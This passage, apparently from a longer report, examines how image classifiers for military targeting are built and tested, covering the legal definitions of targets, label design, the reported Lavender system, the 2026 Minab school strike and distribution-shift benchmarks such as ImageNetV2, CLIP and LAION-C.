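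The third step assumes that a picture's numbers are roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for the surroundings:

$$e_{\text{picture}} \approx e_{\text{class}} + e_{\text{surroundings}}$$

If tanks appear in snow, mud, forests and streets, these settings roughly cancel out in the average, and subtracting the average leaves the setting of the individual picture. If every tank stands in snow, the average also contains the snow, so subtracting it removes the snow along with the tank. Such a collection is the most likely to produce a snow shortcut, and the method would be least able to reveal it there.

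Alblas and colleagues first tried the method on a classifier that identified 93 dog breeds with 90% accuracy. The method found nine groups of pictures, including puppies, dogs in snow and dogs at shows, but left 53% of the 887 test pictures ungrouped. The classifier's accuracy was lowest, at 71%, in a group described as having cluttered backgrounds and low resolution. That group had only 14 pictures, of which the classifier got 10 right, so chance could explain the lower accuracy.

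They then damaged every test picture with artificial snow, rain, motion blur, dark bars or a blacked-out area, at four strengths. The classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 38%. This time the method assigned every picture to one of three groups. Snow and rain formed one, with descriptions such as "noise-overlay". Most of the pictures with dark bars formed another, described as "vertical occlusion". The third combined motion blur with blacked-out areas, and its description included "cropped", "blur" and, wrongly, "indoor". Even mildly damaged pictures ended up in the right group. As with the planted tags, the researchers knew what damage they had added, which made it easy to recognise.

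The results for military vehicles were less useful. The researchers used a zero-shot classifier, itself a CLIP-type model, on 289 pictures from three public videos from Ukraine. A zero-shot classifier receives the names of the classes but no training pictures for them. The model's accuracy was 81% on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third.

The groups were tight and well separated, but they largely followed the videos. Two of them had nearly the same description:

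| Description of the group | Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting | 57 | 44% |
| angle, lighting, color, background, occlusion | 34 | 82% |

The first group came almost entirely from the second video, whose poor image quality was obvious to the researchers but missing from the description. An engineer could have learned more by listing accuracy by video. The classifier and the grouping also used the same vision-language model, so if that model failed to distinguish two conditions, the grouping could miss the difference too.

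The researchers then combined these pictures with two other military collections, for a total of 2,197. Most of the 22 groups contained pictures from only one collection, and the descriptions kept repeating phrases such as "low resolution" and "low contrast". Alblas and colleagues suggest two causes, which they could not separate: vision-language models are trained on fewer pictures of military vehicles than of dogs, and the vehicles appeared in less varied surroundings. They conclude that the method cannot yet replace human analysts but could help them decide what to examine.

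### Features without human names

All these methods eventually rely on words, whether an engineer chooses them or a program generates them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that machines have concepts people have no word for, and that even concepts that seem familiar usually differ from human ones. They give the example of a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model whose activity corresponded fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. They would rather give it a new name, because calling it "sentiment" encourages people to overlook cases where its activity does not match the text's sentiment.

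People can sometimes learn such concepts. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new strategic ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for machine concepts in general. In a small trial, they taught a language model a new word for responses that it would rate highly. The model gave its responses an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt used the word with "extremely", and 3.2 when it used the word with "extremely not".

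They accept that a longer description in ordinary words may be possible, but say it would be cumbersome, like describing a house every time instead of using the word. They doubt that larger models will come to share human concepts, since adversarial examples persist and a machine that surpasses people may work with ideas that people have not had. They also suggest that some heat maps may be hard to interpret because the maps show something people cannot understand, though the faults described above give simpler reasons to distrust many of them.

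If an engineer calls a feature in a weapon's classifier "tank", a commander may assume that it excludes bulldozers and burnt-out wrecks. A new name, such as "feature 812", would at least prevent that assumption, because the commander would have to ask what activates the feature. The engineer can then show pictures that activate it strongly, weakly and not at all, and report how much the system's precision and recall change when the feature is switched off.

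But the grandmasters could see everything on the board that the program could. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues with relabelled pictures showed that some patterns that help classifiers are invisible to people, so nobody can learn to spot them by looking at examples. A state that has to test a weapon before using it could still measure how a feature that detects such a pattern responds to buses, tractors and ambulances. But without knowing what the pattern is, the testers would have little basis for predicting which other objects contain it.

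## Turning a description of a target into training labels

Even if engineers could name every feature a classifier uses, it would still have learned to reproduce its labels. Those labels usually result from a series of decisions that began with somebody's purpose. Suppose an army wants to stop ammunition from reaching the enemy's front line and orders a system that finds the trucks carrying it. The table shows the steps from this order to the finished system.

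| Step | What the army might write down | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop ammunition from reaching the front | Which objects the army may attack |
| Legal category | Trucks that the enemy is using to carry ammunition | How anybody could tell |
| Observable signs | Canvas-covered trucks driving towards the front | What is under the canvas |
| Class list | Truck, car, bus, tank | The canvas, the direction and the driver |
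| Instructions to labellers | Draw a box around every truck that is at least half visible | Trucks behind trees or buildings |
| Labelled set | 10,000 boxes from two training grounds | Other roads, and any doubts that the labellers had |
| Threshold | Flag every truck that scores above 0.8 | The difference between a score of 0.81 and one of 0.99 |

Each step is reasonable on its own and makes the description easier to apply, but by the fourth row the description no longer mentions ammunition or an enemy. An engineer who joins the project at that point could build an excellent truck detector without knowing that the army wanted something else.

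### What the law counts as a target

The second step has a fixed legal definition. Under the law of war, an army may attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, updated March 2026) sets out two tests that an object must pass to be a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

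| Ground | Example | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A warship, a tank or a military radar | What type of object it is |
| Location | A hill | Why that place matters in the present fighting |
| Purpose | A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross | What the enemy intends to do |
| Use | A hotel that houses troops for a time | Who is staying there now |

Only the first ground comes close to defining targets by appearance. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that reacts to the sound, shape and direction of travel of one type of enemy submarine. A merchant ship is unlikely to set it off. A weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over is much more dangerous, because civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape. If an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to take soldiers to the front, the vehicle is a military objective only while the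 army uses it that way.

The second test also applies to warships and tanks. A burnt-out tank still has the nature of a tank, but attacking it again brings no advantage. Some armies fit out armoured personnel carriers as ambulances, and the law protects vehicles assigned to medical work. A vehicle's type is therefore strong evidence that it is a lawful target, but does not prove it.

If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, has become a military objective, the law also requires the attacker to presume that it has not. A class list with only "military" and "civilian" has no label for such doubt.

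### People whose status changes

An object's legal status changes when somebody uses it differently, and a person's can change within seconds. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and a camera can't always show whether they are doing so. In an ICRC example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base remains protected if he means to sell them for his own profit. The same theft would look no different on camera if he did it to help the other side, but the army could then attack him because he would be taking a direct part in hostilities.

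Soldiers gain protection when they surrender, or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless. States have not agreed that any one gesture legally counts as surrender. Belgium and France are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, whereas Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle before raising his hands may move much like one lifting it to fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help, which an observer could mistake for an advance.

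An engineer could add some of these signs to a target profile, so that a system would hold fire when it detected raised hands, for instance. That would protect some soldiers, but to protect them all, the profile would need a sign for every way of surrendering or being wounded, including those its designers had never seen. The ICRC regards the range of such signals as open-ended. It concludes that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that select people by sensor would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

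The paper accepts that these judgements are already hard for soldiers. Its claim that only humans can assess the context reliably rests on legal reasoning, not measured error rates, so it does not show how often soldiers or classifiers would be wrong. The argument about the profile is stronger because it does not depend on comparing the two. Whoever writes the profile decides in advance which signs will count, without having seen the person it will be applied to.

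### One hundred identical trucks

Suppose 100 trucks of the same model and colour are driving along a road, all covered with the same kind of canvas. Thirty carry ammunition for an army and 70 carry food to shops, but the two groups look the same in a picture.

If 30 of 100 trucks are military, a system that calls every truck military finds all 30 but is wrong about the other 70, while one that calls every truck civilian is right about those 70 but misses the 30. A system that flags half the trucks at random will flag about 15 military and 35 civilian ones, so its precision will be about 30%, the same as if it had flagged every truck.

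For every picture *x* of such a truck, the probability that the truck is military is the same:

$$P(\text{military} \mid x) = 0.3$$

Training can teach the classifier that number and nothing more. If it gives every truck a share of 0.3 for "military", its average loss is

$$-0.3\ln 0.3 - 0.7\ln 0.7 \approx 0.61$$

and no other settings can bring the loss on new trucks any lower. A threshold below 0.3 flags all the trucks, and one above 0.3 flags none. With 10,000 pictures instead of 100, an engineer could estimate the share of military trucks more precisely, reducing the standard error from about 4.6 percentage points to about 0.5. But the pictures would still not show which trucks were military. A larger network would have the same difficulty.

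Pictures of tanks in summer would have helped the tank recogniser that relied on snow, because a tank without snow still looks like a tank. But no picture of a truck contains the information missing here, so the army has to get it from somewhere else.

Suppose a drone watched the ammunition depot that morning and recorded every truck that left. The record includes 27 of the 30 military trucks and 7 of the 70 civilian trucks. Those 7 had delivered food to the guards. A system that flags only the trucks on that record has a recall of 27/30 = 90% and a precision of 27/34 = 79%. The improvement comes entirely from knowing where the trucks had been. It is also temporary, because a truck that unloads at noon no longer carries ammunition but looks the same.

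Trucks that look identical to a person may still differ in the sensor data. Ammunition is heavy, so a loaded truck may sit lower on its springs, and a classifier might detect a two-centimetre difference that nobody would notice. But flour is heavy too, so an engineer would have to test whether this difference distinguishes ammunition trucks from flour trucks on the roads where the army will use the system. A high score on the original data would not be enough, because the classifier could also achieve it through a shortcut, such as recognising an army base that appears behind every ammunition truck.

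### Lists of classes

The class list limits what the labels can express. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually well-documented example. The researchers, from the Dutch institute TNO, other research institutes, and defence firms including Kongsberg, Rheinmetall and Hensoldt, wanted to know whether detectors that anyone can download, most of them trained on civilian images, would find people and vehicles in military recordings.

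Their test collection had 3,316 frames from 80 videos, recorded at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway. The vehicles included T-72 battle tanks, armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled howitzers, as well as cars and vans. The labels had only two classes, "person" (5,414 labels) and "vehicle" (5,269). The researchers merged the military and civilian vehicles because the downloaded detectors had learned civilian classes and had no class for a tank.

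The researchers also had to translate the classes of each civilian collection into these two. They relabelled eight classes from MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, as "vehicle", including bicycles, trains and aeroplanes. They did the same with 26 classes from Objects365, including ambulances, fire trucks, sailing boats and hot-air balloons. In VisDrone, a collection of drone pictures of Chinese cities, they counted only cars, vans, trucks and buses, and dropped the bicycles, even though bicycles counted as vehicles in some of the other training collections.

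Such a list changes which detector scores best. On a road with 10 tanks and 90 cars, a detector that reported only the tanks would have a recall of 10% for the class "vehicle". One that reported every tank and car would have a recall of 100%, though an army would probably prefer the first detector for choosing targets.

Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that a human operator would have to judge how threatening a detected vehicle or person was, and say they did not intend the detectors for operational use. For a system that only draws an operator's attention to movement, "vehicle" may be a good class. The danger is that somebody later connects the same detector to a weapon and takes "vehicle detected" to mean "target detected".

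Their pictures also show how a drawing convention can affect a score. The labellers drew the box around a tank so that it included the gun barrel, but detectors trained on civilian vehicles sometimes left the barrel out. Researchers measure how well two boxes match by their *intersection over union*:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that either box covers}}$$

Suppose the label's box is 100 pixels wide and 30 high, and the detector's box covers only the hull, 70 by 30. The IoU is 2,100/3,000 = 0.70. The detection counts as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5 but as a miss at 0.75, even though the detector found the tank. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such a mismatch matters in an operation, where the point is to find the vehicle at all.

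Engineers may also attach assumptions about behaviour to a class. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her several seconds before the crash, but that the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The software repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path.

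The NTSB also found that the software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Its developers obviously knew that people do this, but the definition of a pedestrian they built into the program was much narrower than their own and tied crossing the road to crosswalks. More pictures of people at crosswalks would not have corrected that. The board determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, so the design was one of several failures that led to the crash.

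### Instructions, labels and thresholds

Once the classes are defined, labellers need instructions for applying them. If the instruction is "mark a truck as military if it is carrying military supplies", labellers who can't see the cargo will rely on what they can see, such as green paint or a soldier standing nearby. The labels will then be guesses about the cargo, and a classifier that learns them perfectly will reproduce those guesses.

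Engineers often ask several people to label the same picture and keep the majority answer. With five labellers, a truck gets the label "military" whether all five choose it or only three do. The label therefore doesn't show whether there was doubt, although the law presumes civilian status in cases of doubt. Engineers could preserve this information by recording the share of votes for "military", 1.0 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, or by adding a class for trucks whose use the labellers cannot determine. Both methods work only if the labellers recognise when they are guessing.

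In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published an investigation of Lavender, a system that the Israeli army allegedly used in Gaza. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender used data about people's behaviour to score how likely each resident was to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. One source objected that the training examples of militants included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Others said that the system sometimes flagged police officers and civil defence workers because their patterns of communication resembled those of militants.

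The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the system or its training data, so the account relies on those interviews.

If the account is right, the mistake would be hard to find in the usual test figures. Suppose 90 of every 100 people such a system flags are labelled "militant", so its measured precision is 90%. If a fifth of those 90 are ministry employees with no role in the fighting, only 72 of the 100 are militants, but a test that uses the same labels will count the 18 employees as successes.

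Corroborating evidence may also leave a person's role uncertain. A second Israeli system, Habsora, reportedly checks whether a flagged telephone is at a particular address (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Such a check can reveal a wrong address, but not what the telephone's owner does.

The threshold comes last. If the classifier's score *p* is a trustworthy probability that something is a target, and if someone can put numbers on the harm of a false positive ($C_{FP}$) and of a false negative ($C_{FN}$), then flagging causes less expected harm than not flagging when

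$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN} \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The threshold is 0.9 if striking a civilian truck is nine times as bad as missing a military one, and 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad. The 100 identical trucks each score 0.3, so the system flags none of them in either case.

The law of war does not set a numerical confidence threshold for attacks. In a 2020 chapter on target recognition by deep learning, Joshua Hughes, a legal scholar then at Lancaster University, notes that neither the official commentary on the relevant treaty nor the case law specifies how confident an attacker must be that an attack is aimed at a specific military objective. The ICRC holds that the legal definitions require value judgements that no formula can fully replace. Yet a system with a threshold applies a number in every case. Whoever sets that threshold at 0.8, for example,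 decides how much doubt is acceptable, possibly without any lawyer having seen the figure.

### Checks between the description and the strike

An army does not have to rely on the training labels alone, because in most military practice people check a great deal before anyone fires. Sari describes how NATO forces select targets in advance through a series of filters. Political leaders approve the kinds of target, and analysts study candidates and check that the intelligence about them is accurate and current. Lawyers and commanders then place each candidate on a list of permitted, restricted or forbidden targets. Just before an attack, the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

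A weapon that searches for its own targets takes over some of the last part of this work. If the people who wrote its target profile approved a type of object rather than a particular one, someone or something still has to establish that the object the weapon finds is lawful to attack, and lawyers disagree about when that must happen.

The ICRC says that before switching the weapon on, the user must assess every strike it might make over the whole area and period of its operation, allowing for foreseeable changes. This is feasible only if the legal status of anything that could trigger the weapon is unlikely to change before the strike. Warships largely meet that condition, but trucks borrowed by an army do not. The ICRC therefore wants states to limit such weapons by treaty.

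Sari reads the duty to verify a target differently. He divides it into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits the attack, and establishing which particular person or object is the target. He argues that because the duty concerns the actual person or object the weapon will hit, nobody can fulfil it completely at activation, and part of it remains until the weapon has found something.

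A commander could correctly decide that trucks carrying ammunition are military objectives, and the weapon could later find a truck. On Sari's account, there is still a duty to verify that this truck is carrying ammunition, which a weapon with only a camera and a truck profile cannot do. On the ICRC's account, the commander should not have activated the weapon unless everything that could match the profile was a lawful target.

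Hughes reached a similar conclusion on technical grounds. He argued that deep-learning algorithms cannot comprehend context and can seem to work as intended when they do not. He accepted that they might comply with the law in some very narrow circumstances, but advised against using them in fully autonomous weapons unless they could understand the context of targeting decisions and be explained.

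His view of the technology dates from 2020, and vision-language models can now describe much more of a scene than the classifiers of that time. They might detect that a truck is part of a convoy or that a family is sitting in the back. This context weakens his objection somewhat, but it is still limited to what the sensor recorded. A better model can't determine from a picture of the theft what the man who stole the weapons intended, and it can't identify the contents of a covered truck from an image of the outside.

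### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Most of the evidence reported since then points to an old database entry as the cause. Early commentators blamed artificial intelligence, which does appear in the account.

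The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. NDTV, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that commercial satellite pictures show new walls and separate entrances, apparently complete by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The main US database for choosing targets still listed the site as military.

The *Los Angeles Times* found that an analyst had recorded the change in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to that database, according to The Decoder's article *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

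The press has also reported that the satellite imagery used for the strike was seven years old and did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other dates, because seven-year-old imagery would be from about 2019, after the walls and the football pitch had appeared. The imagery may have been older than reported, or the people who looked at it may not have recognised what it showed.

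Reports differ on how much AI contributed. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts who compile target lists. These sources said the US military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and that the compound was probably on a list people had built up over decades. Albergotti thought AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school.

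Later reports describe a larger role for AI. The US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps commanders choose targets. Senior US officials said that Maven identified high-priority targets in Iran, Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed a lack of time to check targets and cuts to the teams that protect civilians. The article includes Palantir's reply that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

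Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Sources disagree about what Claude, an Anthropic language model that ran inside Maven, did. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News, in *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude did not draw up lists of targets.

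As of late October, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school. The reporting also does not describe a classifier that mistook an image of the school for a barracks. A recommendation from Maven could simply have repeated what was in the database. The best-supported criticism of the AI is that people trusted it to catch an error and it failed to, and even this claim comes secondhand from unnamed officials.

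The school is almost the reverse of the truck example, where no picture could provide the missing information. In Minab, pictures that anyone could buy showed the football pitch, and the military's own analyst had recorded the change. A better classifier, or a person with a recent photograph, might well have prevented the strike. A final check of the missiles' aim would not have helped, because they were aimed at the building on the list.

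Labels of this kind go out of date even if they were all correct at first. Suppose 2% of the sites in a database change from military to civilian use each year and nobody updates the entries. After ten years, about 18% of them are wrong (1 − 0.98¹⁰), and after twenty years, about 33%. The 2% is invented, but the ages are realistic. The Decoder reports that US target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If engineers took training and test labels from such a database, a recent picture of the school in Minab would be labeled "military facility", and a classifier that answered "school" would be marked wrong.

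## How accuracy falls when conditions change

The entry for the school in Minab became wrong because nobody updated the database after the site changed. Training pictures go out of date in a similar way. They record how things looked, how common they were and what they counted as when the pictures were collected. Any of these may differ where a classifier is used, and engineers call such a difference a distribution shift.

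### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* be a picture and *y* its correct label. The probability of meeting a given picture together with a given label can be split in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often each picture appears, and $p(y)$ is how often each class appears. The term $p(y\mid x)$ is the chance that a label is correct for a given picture, and $p(x\mid y)$ describes what the members of a class look like. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use these terms to define three shifts in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. The day and night example in the table is based on theirs, and the other two are invented.

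| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$, the pictures | $p(y\mid x)$, the correct label for each picture | An army trains a tank recogniser on daytime pictures and uses it at night |
| Label shift | $p(y)$, the frequency of each class | $p(x\mid y)$, the look of each class | Half the vehicles in the training pictures are tanks, but only one in five on the road is |
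| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$, the correct label for a picture | $p(x)$, the pictures | A neighbouring country changes sides, so tanks that used to be hostile are now friendly |

A covariate shift changes the kinds of pictures a classifier receives but not their correct labels, so a tank photographed at night should still be labeled a tank. Accuracy falls because training reduces the average loss over the training pictures. If only one in 100 of them shows a night scene, a classifier can get every night scene wrong and still score 99% on the training set.

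Label shift is the easiest of the three to correct. If an engineer knows both the old and the new frequencies, the corrected probabilities are

$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

Suppose the tank recogniser gives a vehicle a trustworthy score of 0.8, which means odds of 4 to 1 that it is a tank. In training, the odds that any vehicle was a tank were 1 to 1, but on this road they are 1 to 4. The corrected odds are therefore 1 to 1, or a probability of 0.5. However, an army seldom knows in advance how many tanks are on a road. Hodge and colleagues also count the arrival of a new class as a label shift, but the formula cannot correct for it because the classifier has no score for that class.

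A concept shift could cut the classifier's accuracy on the neighbour's tanks from 100% to zero overnight, even if the pictures look exactly the same. Somebody would then have to change the labels. More pictures would not help, nor would a program that detects unfamiliar inputs. If only some of the tanks have changed sides, the army also needs information that the picture does not contain, as with the 100 identical trucks.

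Several shifts can happen together. In winter, snow covers vehicles, fewer civilians drive, and the army may requisition snowploughs. Hodge and colleagues also list more ordinary causes, such as a blurred camera, a sensor mounting that has started to vibrate, and a car designed for American roads but imported to Britain.

Developers of safety-critical systems usually write down the conditions in which they claim a system is safe, but the training data may not cover them all. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a European car that recognises traffic signs. The stated conditions exclude Chinese signs but include rare European ones, which the car may fail to recognise because the training set contained too few pictures of them. So when a maker says that a target recogniser works "by day and by night", a buyer should ask how many of the training pictures showed night scenes.

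### The same classifier by day and by night

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of day pictures and 60% of night pictures. If *d* is the share of day pictures, its overall accuracy is

$$A = 0.95\,d + 0.60\,(1-d)$$

A classifier that is right on 95% of daytime pictures and 60% of night pictures has an accuracy of 85.5% + 6% = 91.5% on a test set that is 90% day. If an army then uses it mostly after dark, so that only 30% of the pictures show daylight, its accuracy falls to 28.5% + 42% = 70.5%, even though it performs as well as before in each condition.

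If the maker reported both figures instead of the 91.5%, the buyer could work this out. But in a test set of 1,000 pictures, only 100 would show night scenes, so the 60% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Accuracy in use could then be anywhere from about 64% to 77%. The buyer cares most about the night figure, which the test measured least precisely.

Even when accuracy is reported separately for day and night, the night figure is reliable only if the nights in the test resemble the nights in use. The maker could divide the pictures further, but two kinds of light, five kinds of weather, four viewing angles and three distances make 120 combinations. A test set of 1,000 pictures would have an average of about eight for each.

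### New test sets for old classifiers

Accuracy can fall even when researchers try to keep everything the same. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original ImageNet procedure to build a new test set of 10,000 pictures, ImageNetV2. They took photographs from the same website and roughly the same years, and paid online workers to select the correctly labelled ones under the original instructions.

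Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could not explain drops this large, because the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is about one point.

Recht and colleagues also considered whether engineers had spent years choosing designs that happened to suit the old test pictures. In that case the newest classifiers should have lost the most. But the ranking hardly changed, and the accuracies followed a straight line:

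$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A classifier that was 10 points better than another on the old test was about 11 points better on the new one. The remaining explanation was that the new pictures were slightly harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest of the candidate pictures, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. These classifiers are now old, but the result still matters for test sets, because a supplier who chose slightly clearer photographs could gain several points without intending to mislead anyone.

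Other researchers changed the conditions on purpose. In 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues published ObjectNet, for which people photographed household objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles. In 2021, Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. One contains tissue slides from several hospitals, and another wildlife pictures from many cameras. Models trained with standard methods did substantially worse on images from new hospitals and cameras than on images from familiar ones.

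### Large pre-trained models

Most of the classifiers in those early tests had learned from ImageNet's roughly one million photographs, while CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists CLIP's accuracy on several test sets.

| Test set | What the pictures show | CLIP's accuracy |
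|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original test | Ordinary photographs | 63.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same procedure | 56.0% |
| ObjectNet | Unusual positions and angles | 44.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 42.3% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 69.2% |

CLIP lost about 7 points on ImageNetV2 and 19 on ObjectNet, though the ObjectNet comparison is rough because that set covers only some of ImageNet's classes. ImageNet-R also covers only some of them, which explains how CLIP's score there can be higher than its score on ordinary photographs. The result on sketches is the most striking. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a classifier trained only on ImageNet that scored 68% on ordinary photographs would be expected to score about 14% on sketches.

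A test only measures how a model copes with unfamiliar pictures if the pictures are unfamiliar. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that this is no longer true of ImageNet-C, a standard test that adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression to photographs. They easily found similar pictures in LAION, an open collection of captioned web pictures on which many large models train. So they invented six distortions that the web was unlikely to contain:

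- "Mosaic" rebuilds the picture from small tiles, each of which is another photograph of a similar colour.
- "Vertical lines" redraws it as short, bent strokes.
- "Glitched" shifts strips of it sideways and separates the colours.
- "Luminance checkerboard" makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
- "Geometric shapes" covers it with circles, squares and stars.
- "Stickers" covers it with small pieces of other photographs.

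The resulting test has more than 130,000 pictures from 16 classes. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose assistants (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 19 students. The students saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class. The table gives accuracy averaged over five strengths of each distortion. Random guessing would score about 6%.

| Observer | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | All six |
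|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, best model overall | 48.8% | 53.6% | 70.8% | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 67.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.8% | 45.4% | 65.1% | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 28.0% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 19.9% |
| Best human | 58.0% | 55.3% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Average human | 50.8% | 43.6% | 71.0% | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 47.0% |

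Only a few years earlier, people had done far better than any model on distorted pictures. In this test, the best model beat the best human scores overall, but its lead came entirely from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers distortions. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best human" row combines the scores of several people.

The models may have scored highly without recognising the objects. At the strongest setting, the stickers covered about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models relied on what remained of the background. Such a shortcut would fail for a vehicle in an unusual place.

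Li and colleagues also report that the models made different mistakes from people, with error consistency between 0 and about 0.4. This evidence is weaker than it seems because no two students saw the same picture, so the study could not measure how far people agreed with each other. On an older set of distorted pictures, agreement between people was only about 0.39.

The researchers also trained one large model on more than 336,000 pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy on pictures with the strongest vertical lines rose from 19% to 90%. The pictures had therefore contained enough information to classify them, and the model had done badly because the distortion was new to it.

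GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, so newer assistants may well do better. In Xu and colleagues' 2026 comparison, networks' errors still did not match those of humans on more ordinary distortions.

### Broader categories or familiar pictures

CLIP's success with sketches has two possible explanations. It may have learned a broader category of "dog" than earlier classifiers did, one that covers drawings as well as photographs. Or its training set may have contained so many drawings of dogs that the test no longer measured how it handles unfamiliar kinds of images. The same group of researchers has published evidence for both explanations.

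In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training pictures that most resembled the test. They measured the similarity $s$ of two pictures by comparing the lists of numbers that a CLIP model produced for them. For every test picture *t*, they deleted any web picture *x* that was more similar to it than anything in ImageNet was:

$$s(t,x) > \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t,x')$$

If the closest ImageNet picture to a sketch of a dog had a similarity of 0.6, for example, the researchers removed every web picture with a higher similarity to that sketch. For the sketches, this removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. The researchers then trained CLIP again from scratch.

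CLIP's accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, far above the 14% the researchers would have expected from training on ImageNet. They concluded that close resemblance between training and test pictures was not the main reason for CLIP's success. But they acknowledged that many other sketches remained in the training set, and they left open whether CLIP could recognise a sketched dog after seeing only sketched cats and photographed dogs.

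Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, went further and removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the unlabelled pictures. At least 6.4% of the pictures left over from the 2023 experiment, well over 10 million, turned out to be renditions. The researchers then trained versions of CLIP on three sets of 57 million pictures each. The table shows the models' average accuracy on test sets cleared of misplaced pictures.

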